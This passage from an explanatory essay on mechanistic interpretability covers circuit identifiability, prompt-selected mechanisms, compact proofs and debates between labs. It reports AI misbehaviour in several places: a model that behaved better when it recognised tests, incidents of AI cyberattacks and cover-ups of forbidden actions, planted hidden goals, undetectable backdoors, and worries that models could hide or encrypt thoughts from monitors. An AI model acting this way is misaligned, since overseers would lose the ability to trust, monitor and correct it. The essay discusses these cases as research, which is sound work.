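| Q alone | yes | 0 | 1 |
| P and Q | yes | 1 | 1 |

The network outputs 1 in both cases, so only the largest explanation fits. The extra interventions ruled out the other explanations, which simplicity had failed to do, because they tested the part each explanation had left out.

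Méloux and colleagues suggest a general requirement that an explanation account for every part of the network, or show that any part it leaves out makes no difference. They found that preferring sparse circuits did not single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that using one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. The adversary in parameter decomposition enforces a similar requirement, and it increased the explanation of one word from six pieces to 150. Stricter tests can thus leave fewer explanations but make the remaining ones harder to understand. They also depend on finding the right interventions. P and Q are obvious duplicates in the example, but two routes in a language model might duplicate each other only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which ones.

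### Is prediction and control enough?

Some researchers don't think that explanations need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. Physicists use whichever is more convenient. A similar attitude decided one dispute about distributed alignment search. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues showed that an intervention can succeed by activating a normally dormant pathway, so that the resulting explanation misdescribes the network. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that such an explanation still lets people predict and manipulate the network.

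That reply is sufficient for someone who only needs to change what a model does. It doesn't establish which procedure the model follows, because a dormant pathway is by definition not how the model normally reaches its answer. Control in the tested cases may also not carry over to other cases.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes a pragmatic view, but it recommends that researchers state which interventions an explanation has to predict, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured errors. Whether the explanation is identifiable depends on all of these as well as on the network. If several explanations fit equally well, the paper recommends reporting all of them rather than just one. This seems the most honest policy, and it need not conflict with the belief that there is one true procedure, since anyone who believes that still needs evidence to identify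 it. Current practice falls short of these recommendations. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section stating the assumptions under which its evidence would single out a causal explanation.

### How hard is it to find the rivals?

To report every circuit that fits a network equally well, researchers would first have to find them all. Each part of a network can be in a circuit or out of it, so a network with only 100 parts has 2<sup>100</sup> possible circuits, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. That is too many to check, and there may be no good shortcut. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) proved that many versions of the search for circuits are computationally intractable, meaning that in the worst case, the time any known method needs grows too fast with the size of the network to be practical. Many versions remain intractable even when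 an approximate answer is enough.

These results cover the worst case, and networks produced by ordinary training may be easier. The same work also identifies more modest questions about circuits that a computer can answer efficiently. In practice, researchers use shortcuts, such as scoring each part separately and keeping the highest-scoring ones. A shortcut may find a circuit that works, but it doesn't rule out others. Someone who wants to hide a behaviour can also create a hard case on purpose. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some planted behaviours provably can't be detected by any efficient inspection of the weights.

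## How much of the procedure comes from the prompt rather than the weights?

A language model can follow different procedures with the same weights, depending on the prompt. A user might ask it to choose between Ana and Ben by stopping at the first difference (Procedure A) or by adding up points (Procedure B). The weights alone would not show which instructions the model was about to receive.

In this respect a model resembles an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. The Python interpreter is the same file whether it is running a chess engine or payroll software. An engineer who had read all its code would know what every Python instruction does, but not which program someone was going to run. To find that out, the engineer would need to see the program or observe the interpreter running it. For a model, the equivalent of observing the interpreter is recording the model's activations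 on a particular prompt.

The prompt's share of the procedure ranges from nearly everything to very little, depending on how fully it spells out a method. Most prompts don't spell one out. If the prompt is "Who should we hire?" followed by some facts, the model has to supply the steps itself, and those must come from training.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Prompts that give examples instead of instructions fall between those extremes. A language model given "hot: cold, big: small, wet:" will usually write "dry". Researchers call this in-context learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the examples in a prompt as temporary training data that the network uses during a forward pass without changing its weights.

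Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, studied a very simple version. They trained small transformers on sequences of ten symbols. Each sequence came from one of a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the chance of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. The network had to predict the next symbol, and its predictions matched four strategies:

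| | Counts single symbols | Counts pairs of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| **Retrieval** | finds the training chains with similar symbol frequencies and uses their stored probabilities | finds the training chains with similar pairs and uses their stored probabilities |
| **Inference** | predicts each symbol as often as it has appeared so far | predicts whatever has followed the current symbol so far |

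After the sequence ABABABA, counting single symbols gives B a 3/7 probability of coming next, while counting pairs makes B almost certain because B has followed every earlier A.

The dominant strategy depended on the number of training chains, the amount of training and the length of the prompt. Only prompt length can vary after training. In some networks trained on 32 chains, pair-based retrieval dominated after a short prompt, and counting single symbols played a larger role as the prompt grew.

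Park and colleagues inferred most of this from outputs, by finding the weighted mixture of the four strategies that best matched the network's predictions. The fit was almost perfect, but policy capturing can also fit almost perfectly while getting the steps wrong. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, went further and predicted networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, without looking at the weights. They used a formula with three adjustable numbers that weighs a memorising strategy against a generalising one. It worked for guessing the contents of an urn, linear regression and a classification task.

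Gibson, Cui and Reddy provided the internal evidence in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026). They returned to the Markov chains and traced a circuit for each of the four strategies by ablating connections one at a time. In the networks that retrieve by pairs, the early parts encode each pair of neighbouring symbols, attention averages these codes into a single summary, and later neurons combine the summary with the current symbol to make the prediction. When the researchers inserted the summary from one chain's sequence into a run on another chain's sequence, the network predicted according to the first chain.

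This is good evidence that the prompt selects among tables of probabilities stored in the weights. But the network encodes, averages and looks up in the same way whichever table it uses. The larger choice, between retrieving and inferring, was mostly made during training. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains memorised them, while those trained on more learned to generalise. Near 94, the outcome depended on the random starting point. With up to roughly 7,000 chains, networks that had learned to generalise were expected to return to memorising if training went on long enough.

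### Different mechanisms within one trained model

Better evidence for the prompt's influence comes from full-sized language models. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, examined how nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, look up a fact in the prompt. For example, given the prompt "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?", a model could find the answer by its position in the fourth clause, by matching the name "Tim", or by following a pointer that leads directly to "tea".

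All three give the same answer, so the researchers used an interchange intervention. They ran the model on a second prompt, "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?", and copied the activations at its last position into the run on the first prompt. Each mechanism then predicts a different answer to the first prompt:

| What the copied activations pass on | Predicted answer |
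|---|---|
| The clause's position (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer (pie) | pie |

The models used position, the name and the pointer, in proportions that depended on where the fact was. In a list of 20 clauses, position controlled the answer near the beginning and end, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of one model's answers, and the name and the pointer mattered more. Moving a fact within the prompt can therefore change how a model looks it up. The answer "pie" is ambiguous evidence for a pointer, because the copied activations might already have contained the finished answer, so the researchers ran a separate test to rule that out.

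A similar division of work can occur in small networks. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers to sort 16 numbers. Depending on the initial weights, removing the second layer's attention either did no harm or reduced the share of correctly sorted lists to about zero. In most of the networks that needed the second layer, the first was still enough whenever the next number was only one higher, but the second took over as the gap grew. An ablation tested only on closely spaced numbers would have suggested that the second layer's attention did nothing.

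Xun (2026), in *Evidence-Type Competition*, trained a small model to predict how changing one quantity, X, affects another, Y. In the test cases, raising X raised Y, but a hidden factor made them move in opposite directions in ordinary observations. When the prompt contained both observations and experiments, the model got the direction of the effect right in 18 of 50 cases and backwards in 19. After Xun deleted the observations from the prompt, the same model was right in 7 of 9 cases. Xun concludes that the capability is in the weights, but the context determines whether the model uses it.

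The deletion shows that the model could use the experiments, but not that the prompt switched it from one procedure to another. A model that always fit a single line to whatever records it was given could behave in much the same way, because deleting misleading records would improve its line.

### Writing a task into the activations

In some cases researchers can isolate what the prompt contributes. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, did this for simple tasks such as giving a word's opposite, translating it into French or naming a country's capital. Their method has three steps:

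1. Run the model on many prompts containing examples of the task, and average the output of each attention head at the end of the prompt.
2. Run it on prompts whose example answers are in random order, so that they teach nothing. Put back one head's average at a time, and measure how much more likely the right answer becomes.
3. Add together the averages from the heads with the largest effects across tasks (ten heads in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters).

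The sum is the function vector for that task. The researchers then gave the model a single word with no examples and added the vector to its activations about a third of the way through the layers. They tested only words that the model got right when it had ten examples. Across six tasks, adding the vector raised GPT-J's accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and the largest Llama 2 model's from 8.2% to 83.8%. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. With the vector, GPT-J completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of x 67.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% without it.

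Adding the vector in the late layers had far less effect, which suggests that the layers after it carry out the procedure. Todd and colleagues describe the vector as triggering a procedure rather than performing it. The prompt selects the function, but how the model computes it depends on the weights. A prompt containing ten of a team leader's past choices might likewise produce a vector for "choose as this leader would". A researcher who found that vector would still not know whether the model stops at the first difference between the options or adds up points.

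*Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors tend to work only at certain tokens, such as the colon before an answer, and that in Gemma 3 models its researchers could not get them to work without examples.

### One decision, many passes

A model that writes out its reasoning makes a decision over many passes, each of which adds one token:

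next token = draw(model(weights, prompt + everything written so far))

The word "draw" matters because the software usually picks each token at random, in line with the model's probabilities. Suppose a model asked to choose between Ana and Ben has a 70% chance of beginning "Experience matters most" and a 30% chance of beginning "Let's score them both". If the rest of its reasoning follows from that opening, it uses Procedure A in seven runs out of ten and Procedure B in the other three. The weights and the prompt then fix only the odds. (Whether the written steps are the ones that produce the answer is a separate question.)

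Studies of models' judgements therefore often report frequencies. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, collected 60 answers to each version of a moral dilemma from each of 22 models, varying the question's wording and the order of the options. They then added details, such as making the people in danger the decision-maker's own family. This made breaking a moral rule more likely in nearly every model, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The details changed the verdicts, but not necessarily the procedure, since Procedure B also gives different totals when the facts about Ana change.

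An agent's decisions depend on even more than the model's weights and the prompt. Van Duijn and colleagues define an agent built on a language model as the model plus a "harness", ordinary code that writes the prompts, calls tools such as web search, keeps track of the results and runs the model again. Some of the agent's procedure is in the harness, where a programmer can read it, and some depends on what the tools return, which can change from day to day. For example, a hiring agent might choose Ana because a search happened to return her reference first.

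There is almost no evidence from inside models about how agents reach decisions over many calls. The chapter on interpretability for agents in the textbook by van Duijn and colleagues is organised around methods for examining a single model, including circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders. The attribution graph for the case where Claude ignored a rigged calculation tool covers one result from one tool. The Sokoban network carries a plan from move to move, but it is tiny and uses neither language nor tools. A comparable account of an agent would have to follow information from the activations into the text, out to a tool and back, perhaps hundreds of times.

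### Reading weights without running them

Researchers have recently given a language model weights as text and asked it what the weights do. According to Ahmed (2026), Takehi and colleagues reported in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* that GPT-6 Astra could use a small network's weights to name the game the network had learned to play. But it could not tell from weights alone which of two language models was sycophantic, meaning inclined to flatter users and agree with them. It succeeded once it could inspect their attention patterns, which exist only when a model runs.

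In November 2026 Ahmed tested the reading claim with a different model, Claude Opus 5.5. He gave it every weight of small image-recognition networks, about 125,000 numbers each, with no tools and no way to run the networks. Claude worked out by arithmetic that training on one network had stopped after about three updates. It also correctly identified CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs of animals and vehicles, and worked out which of a network's ten outputs were for vehicles.

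Ahmed then changed the order of the outputs. Claude found the vehicle group in its new place but named the outputs as if they were still in the usual order, so all nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong. It mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one trained on animal photographs, and labelled the output for trees "frog". Apparently it was combining real patterns in the outer layers with its memory of famous datasets.

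These were mostly single runs, and Ahmed never asked Claude to calculate a network's output for a given input, which would have tested more directly whether it could follow the computation. He also accepts that tracing 125,000 weights without a calculator may be infeasible for any reader. A related system, Weight Oracles, does much better, simulating small transformers with up to 99% accuracy, although simulating a network is a way of running it. The system uses language models trained specially to read weights and passes some operations to ordinary code.

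Researchers have read procedures from weights, including the Clock algorithm and the procedure in the Sokoban network's kernels, but they also ran those networks to check their interpretations. Each network performed only one task.

### The rule that does the selecting

The weights are still just as important, because a prompt's effect depends on how they process it, just as a Python program does nothing without an interpreter. A complete account of a model's weights would therefore include the rule that determines which procedure each prompt brings about, as well as the model's defaults, such as how it compares applicants when nobody tells it how.

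Researchers can already work out parts of such a rule. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined their three lookup mechanisms into one causal model that takes into account the fact's position in the list. Its predictions of the next token's probabilities agreed 95% with those of the language models, and it remained accurate when they put the facts in much longer, more natural text. At that level of description, the models follow one procedure whose steps depend on position. Someone could also describe a model that switches between Procedures A and B as following a single larger procedure, but the description would be useful only if it included what triggers the switch.

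For now, researchers who describe a language model's procedure need to specify which prompts the description covers. Recording activations can establish what happens inside the model on the prompts they try, but the model may have a procedure that none of those prompts triggers. An engineer reading an interpreter's code can find an instruction that no program has used. If researchers could find untriggered procedures by reading a model's weights, that would be a strong reason to study the weights directly.

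## How are claimed procedures tested, and is full reverse engineering worth pursuing?

Reading weights could reveal a procedure that no prompt has triggered yet, but only if the reading is correct. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation explanatorily faithful if it matches the network's activations at each layer as well as its outputs. Interchange interventions test for this, but several procedures can pass them on the same network, so researchers have also looked for other tests.

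### Networks with a known answer

A method for finding procedures should at least be able to find one that someone has deliberately built into a network. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The programming language contains only operations that a transformer's layers can carry out. Someone could write Procedure B in this language and compile it into a network known to add up points. If an interpretability method then identified a procedure that stops at the first difference, the method would be wrong.

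Compiled weights are much tidier than trained ones, because most of them are zero and each quantity has its own place in the activations. A method could therefore do well on compiled networks and fail on ordinary ones. InterpBench, a collection of test networks from 2024, narrows this gap by training networks to contain a known circuit. The researchers swap values between runs and penalise the network if the result differs from what the chosen algorithm predicts. They also penalise it when parts outside the intended circuit affect the output. They reported that the trained networks kept the circuits of the Tracr networks they were based on, while being more realistic.

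Researchers are less certain what procedure these more realistic networks follow. Nobody wrote the weights, so the only evidence is that each network passes the interchange tests it was trained on, and more than one algorithm may fit those results. InterpBench is therefore better for checking whether a method finds the right parts than for checking whether it finds the only correct algorithm. Success on either kind of network is also weak evidence that a method will work on large language models, because the test networks are small and their tasks are simple.

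In full-sized models, researchers have planted goals instead of algorithms. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, cites an experiment in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it without being told what it was. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report a similar test in which AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model. Agents that could read descriptions of the model's activations, produced by natural language autoencoders, did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without access to the model's training data. This is a good test of whether a tool reveals something important about a large model, but an investigator can name a hidden goal correctly without knowing how the model gets from the goal to an action.

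### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

Someone who knows how a network works should be able to tell when it will go wrong. Gao and colleagues did this for one circuit when they predicted that their model would close long nested lists with too few brackets. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, developed a more general method. In one of their tasks, a language model has to say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The proposed algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower bound and below the upper one, and answers "yes" if both are true. The method works like this:

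1. On familiar prompts, with prices in dollars, use interchange interventions to find where the model stores an intermediate result of the algorithm.
2. Give the model an unfamiliar prompt, such as one with prices in lira. Copy whatever is now in that place into runs on several familiar prompts that the model answered correctly.
3. See how strongly those runs now favour the answer that the model gave to the unfamiliar prompt. If they favour it strongly, the model was probably using its usual procedure, so predict that its answer is right. Otherwise, predict that it is wrong.

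The method doesn't require knowing the correct answer to the unfamiliar question. Huang and colleagues tested it on five tasks, using AUROC to measure how well it told correct answers from incorrect ones. On familiar inputs, methods based on causal variables did about as well as the model's own confidence, or slightly better. They did clearly better on unfamiliar inputs, and this method improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

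This is good evidence that the intermediate result matters beyond the examples used to find it. Artificial maps between a network and an algorithm tend to fail that kind of test. But the test checks only the values that researchers have located. If one model compared the price with the bound by subtraction and another by lookup, but both stored the same yes/no result, the method would make the same predictions for both. The method also worked on some of the tasks for which researchers had identified only part of the mechanism. A partial mechanism can therefore be enough for catching mistakes, but the method's success doesn't establish a complete procedure.

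It is also not enough for the parts to be readable. Google DeepMind's team expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features to handle unfamiliar inputs better than ordinary probes, but reports that they mostly did not. Huang and colleagues got different results, possibly because they chose values for their effect on the answer, while a sparse autoencoder is trained to find features that help rebuild the activations.

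### Proofs that get shorter

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested explanations of how models work by trying to use them to prove how accurate the models are. They trained 151 small transformers, each with about 8,300 weights, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The easiest way to prove such a network's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million possible inputs and count the right answers. This requires no understanding of the network, but it quickly becomes impossible as networks and inputs grow.

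The researchers worked out that the network's one attention head pays about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number just below it, and copies whatever it attends to into the output. If the input is 41, 40, 40, 40, then 41 gets about 53% of the attention, since 3.44 / (3.44 + 3) = 0.53. If the other three numbers are 39s, it gets about 80%. The order of the numbers has almost no effect. A proof can use these facts to cover many inputs at once:

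| Proof | What it uses | Operations needed | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | nothing about how the network works | about 2<sup>47</sup> | 99.92% |
| Cubic | the network's separate paths, and the fact that order hardly matters | about 2<sup>25</sup> | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | the fuller account of how the network attends and copies | about 2<sup>21</sup> | 70.2% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding and that more faithful explanations gave better guarantees.

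The guaranteed accuracy falls to 70.2%, even though the networks are right 99.92% of the time, because the proof has to assume that the parts the researchers can't explain always do as much damage as possible. This worst-case assumption is similar to the adversary in parameter decomposition. Even in these tiny networks, the unexplained parts looked like noise. Each error was small, but their worst possible combination could be large. Gross and colleagues call this a key challenge for the method, and it should get worse in networks with more layers.

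A short proof with a good guarantee shows that the weights contain the structure it uses, and that this structure is enough to ensure the stated accuracy over the whole set of inputs. The accuracy figure alone is not evidence of understanding, because brute force gives a better figure. The proof also doesn't rule out a different description that would support an equally short proof.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation. A program takes the network's weights and the proposed explanation, and returns a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. The paper cites follow-up work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). Wu and colleagues studied networks trained on the operations of finite groups, such as addition on a clock. With their explanation, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of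 the networks they trained on one such group. They could get no useful guarantee from earlier published explanations alone, which suggests that proofs can expose gaps that less formal tests miss.

### Two laboratories change course

Google DeepMind's team announced in its post that it had stopped pursuing complete reverse engineering. The post's first author, Neel Nanda, was also first author of the paper on the Clock algorithm. The team now chooses problems it thinks matter for making advanced AI safe, tries the simplest methods first, and measures its progress on concrete tasks.

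The team had been disappointed by the field's progress, including its own. Sparse autoencoders still made sizeable errors that showed no sign of going away. When researchers remove part of a network, other parts often compensate, which makes interventions hard to interpret. Important behaviour also increasingly depends on random sampling, long conversations and tool calls. The team calls reverse engineering "one bet among several" and wants researchers to judge it by what it achieves on practical tasks, but doesn't say that it is useless or should stop.

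Its main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's existing safety tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, but the model had also become better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the best direction by comparing just two prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. Nobody knew the steps by which the model recognised a test or decided how to behave in one.

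The example supports the view that partial understanding can be very useful. But Google DeepMind's team also says that a core difficulty in such work is verifying that a change in behaviour comes from the model no longer recognising the test rather than from a side effect of the intervention. To interpret the 8%, researchers need to know more about the mechanism, though not necessarily all of it.

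A year later, Anthropic's team announced its own move, from mapping models' internal mechanisms to understanding them in plain language. Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now uses monitors based on such translations in production, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

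Part of the reason is that the company has more incidents to investigate. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks by AI systems on real people and computers, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time, or what in its situation led it to act. They can often make progress on these questions without a full account of the model's steps. The team is also still doing basic research on how models think and generalise.

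### The case for the whole mechanism

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal view from a researcher who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse models, defends the original aim. It compares understanding a network to using a debugger. A programmer who looks for a fault by printing a few values at a time learns little from each attempt and may be misled. A debugger lets the programmer watch the program run, which may reveal several wrong assumptions at once. The researcher thinks the difference matters most when behaviour can't settle the question, such as whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims.

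The essay also argues that understanding will last longer than methods that merely happen to work. Future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones, and developers who don't know why a safety measure works can't tell when it is about to fail.

As evidence of progress, the essay compares a 2022 study of how a model chooses between two names with OpenAI's newer work on sparse models. The circuit in the 2022 study contained more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the neurons. The sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favors the newer work because the sparse models were trained to have simple circuits, as the essay partly acknowledges. The essay also notes that randomly chosen parts of a sparse model are much harder to understand than the parts in the published circuits.

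The next goal is a fully readable model about as capable as GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model. Patterns found in that model might then help with GPT-2. According to the essay, every existing method still scores zero on the strictest available tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones. The essay acknowledges that a full understanding may be impossible.

Bushnaq and colleagues at Goodfire are also trying to find complete mechanisms. Their emoticon edit needed only one piece of the decomposed weights, but they want the pieces to explain the whole computation. Cammarata, also at Goodfire, would skip the decomposition and study neurons and circuits directly, an approach he calls "rapid normal science".

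### Is there a short account to find?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that AI models are complex systems, and that it may be impossible to compress one into an account small enough for a person to understand. They prefer to work from the top down, starting with patterns that represent whole concepts rather than with individual neurons and circuits. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, apparently Hendrycks, called Google DeepMind's change of course "entirely foreseeable".

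Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more hopeful, but they agree that mechanistic interpretability depends on this point. They assume that people can understand the algorithms that allow neural networks to generalise, and they call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They present it as a conjecture, and it allows for networks that memorise some answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb.

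The evidence so far supports the conjecture for some small networks and for a few steps in larger ones, such as Llama's addition of months. The evidence from a model much smaller than Llama is less encouraging, because its choice of the word "her" involves 150 pieces.

A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision* argues that full human understanding of an AI system is unattainable, because the system takes in more of the world's detail than any person could hold. A more modest goal is for a person to be able to answer any particular question about the model, given enough time. The commenter thinks this is also unattainable if the answer must be certain, because the person would have to rule out hidden structure anywhere in the network that might overturn it. Another commenter, a mathematician, wonders whether each region of possible inputs might have a good explanation even if no single explanation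 covers them all.

That possibility seems realistic for language models, which look up facts in different ways depending on the prompt. How much it matters depends on the question. A correct account of how the model compared Ana and Ben in prompts like the company's would serve a rejected applicant well. Someone who wants to be sure that no prompt can trigger a dangerous procedure needs to know about the whole network. That goal provides the strongest case for complete reverse engineering, but it also faces the greatest obstacles.

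### Does safety require one?

Google DeepMind's team thinks safety research can succeed without complete explanations, and the work on Sonnet 4.5 is one example. Supporters of the ambitious approach reply that such successes may not last. If developers train a model to satisfy a monitor, the model may learn to hide whatever the monitor detects. One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision* suggests a deeper understanding would let developers correct the cause of a problem and might be harder to evade. Another warns that an AI might encrypt its thoughts so that a monitor couldn't read them.

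These are reasons not to rely on monitors alone, and Anthropic's team doesn't. They give less reason to expect a full explanation to arrive in time. Supporters have no example yet of a complete account that caught something dangerous in a leading model after simpler methods missed it. The first question in the open problems chapter of *Understanding AI from the Inside* is when mechanistic understanding is necessary.

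Part of the disagreement is about how science makes progress. Google DeepMind's team wants work that pays off within about ten years and says researchers easily fool themselves without practical tests. A critic in the comments replies that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and that demanding a plan discourages important discoveries. Another commenter answers that most progress comes from small improvements. Both can be right about science in general, so the answer depends on how much time there is. Google DeepMind's team thinks advanced AI is likely enough to arrive within two to five years that it favours work that would help by then.

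### What AI researchers change

Gao and colleagues needed about a day of a researcher's time to explain each of their simple circuits. At that rate, nobody could explain a large model by hand, but AI agents can now do some of the work. Tigges and colleagues had agents write descriptions of neurons. Using these descriptions, a model wrote new text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is a demanding test of whether a description captures what activates a neuron, because the model had to produce an example instead of recognising one.

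Google DeepMind's team also counts the use of agents among the field's successes, and one of the commenters who favour the ambitious approach is optimistic partly because of automation. That optimism may well be justified if the main obstacle is the number of hours needed, because agents could label every neuron, propose circuits and try to break one another's explanations.

Automation does less to answer Hendrycks and Hiscott. If the shortest faithful account of a model is millions of pages long, no person could read it, even if agents might be able to write it. People would have to ask an AI system about its contents and trust the reply. The commenter who called full understanding unattainable had explicitly said that this kind of delegation doesn't count as a person understanding a model.

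Compact proofs partly address this problem, because a computer can check a proof even if the explanation behind it is too long for people to understand. People would still have to state precisely what they wanted proved. That is easy for a claim like "the network picks the largest number", but nobody has a comparable definition of a fair choice between applicants. The unexplained noise would also have to shrink a great deal before a proof about a language model could guarantee anything useful.
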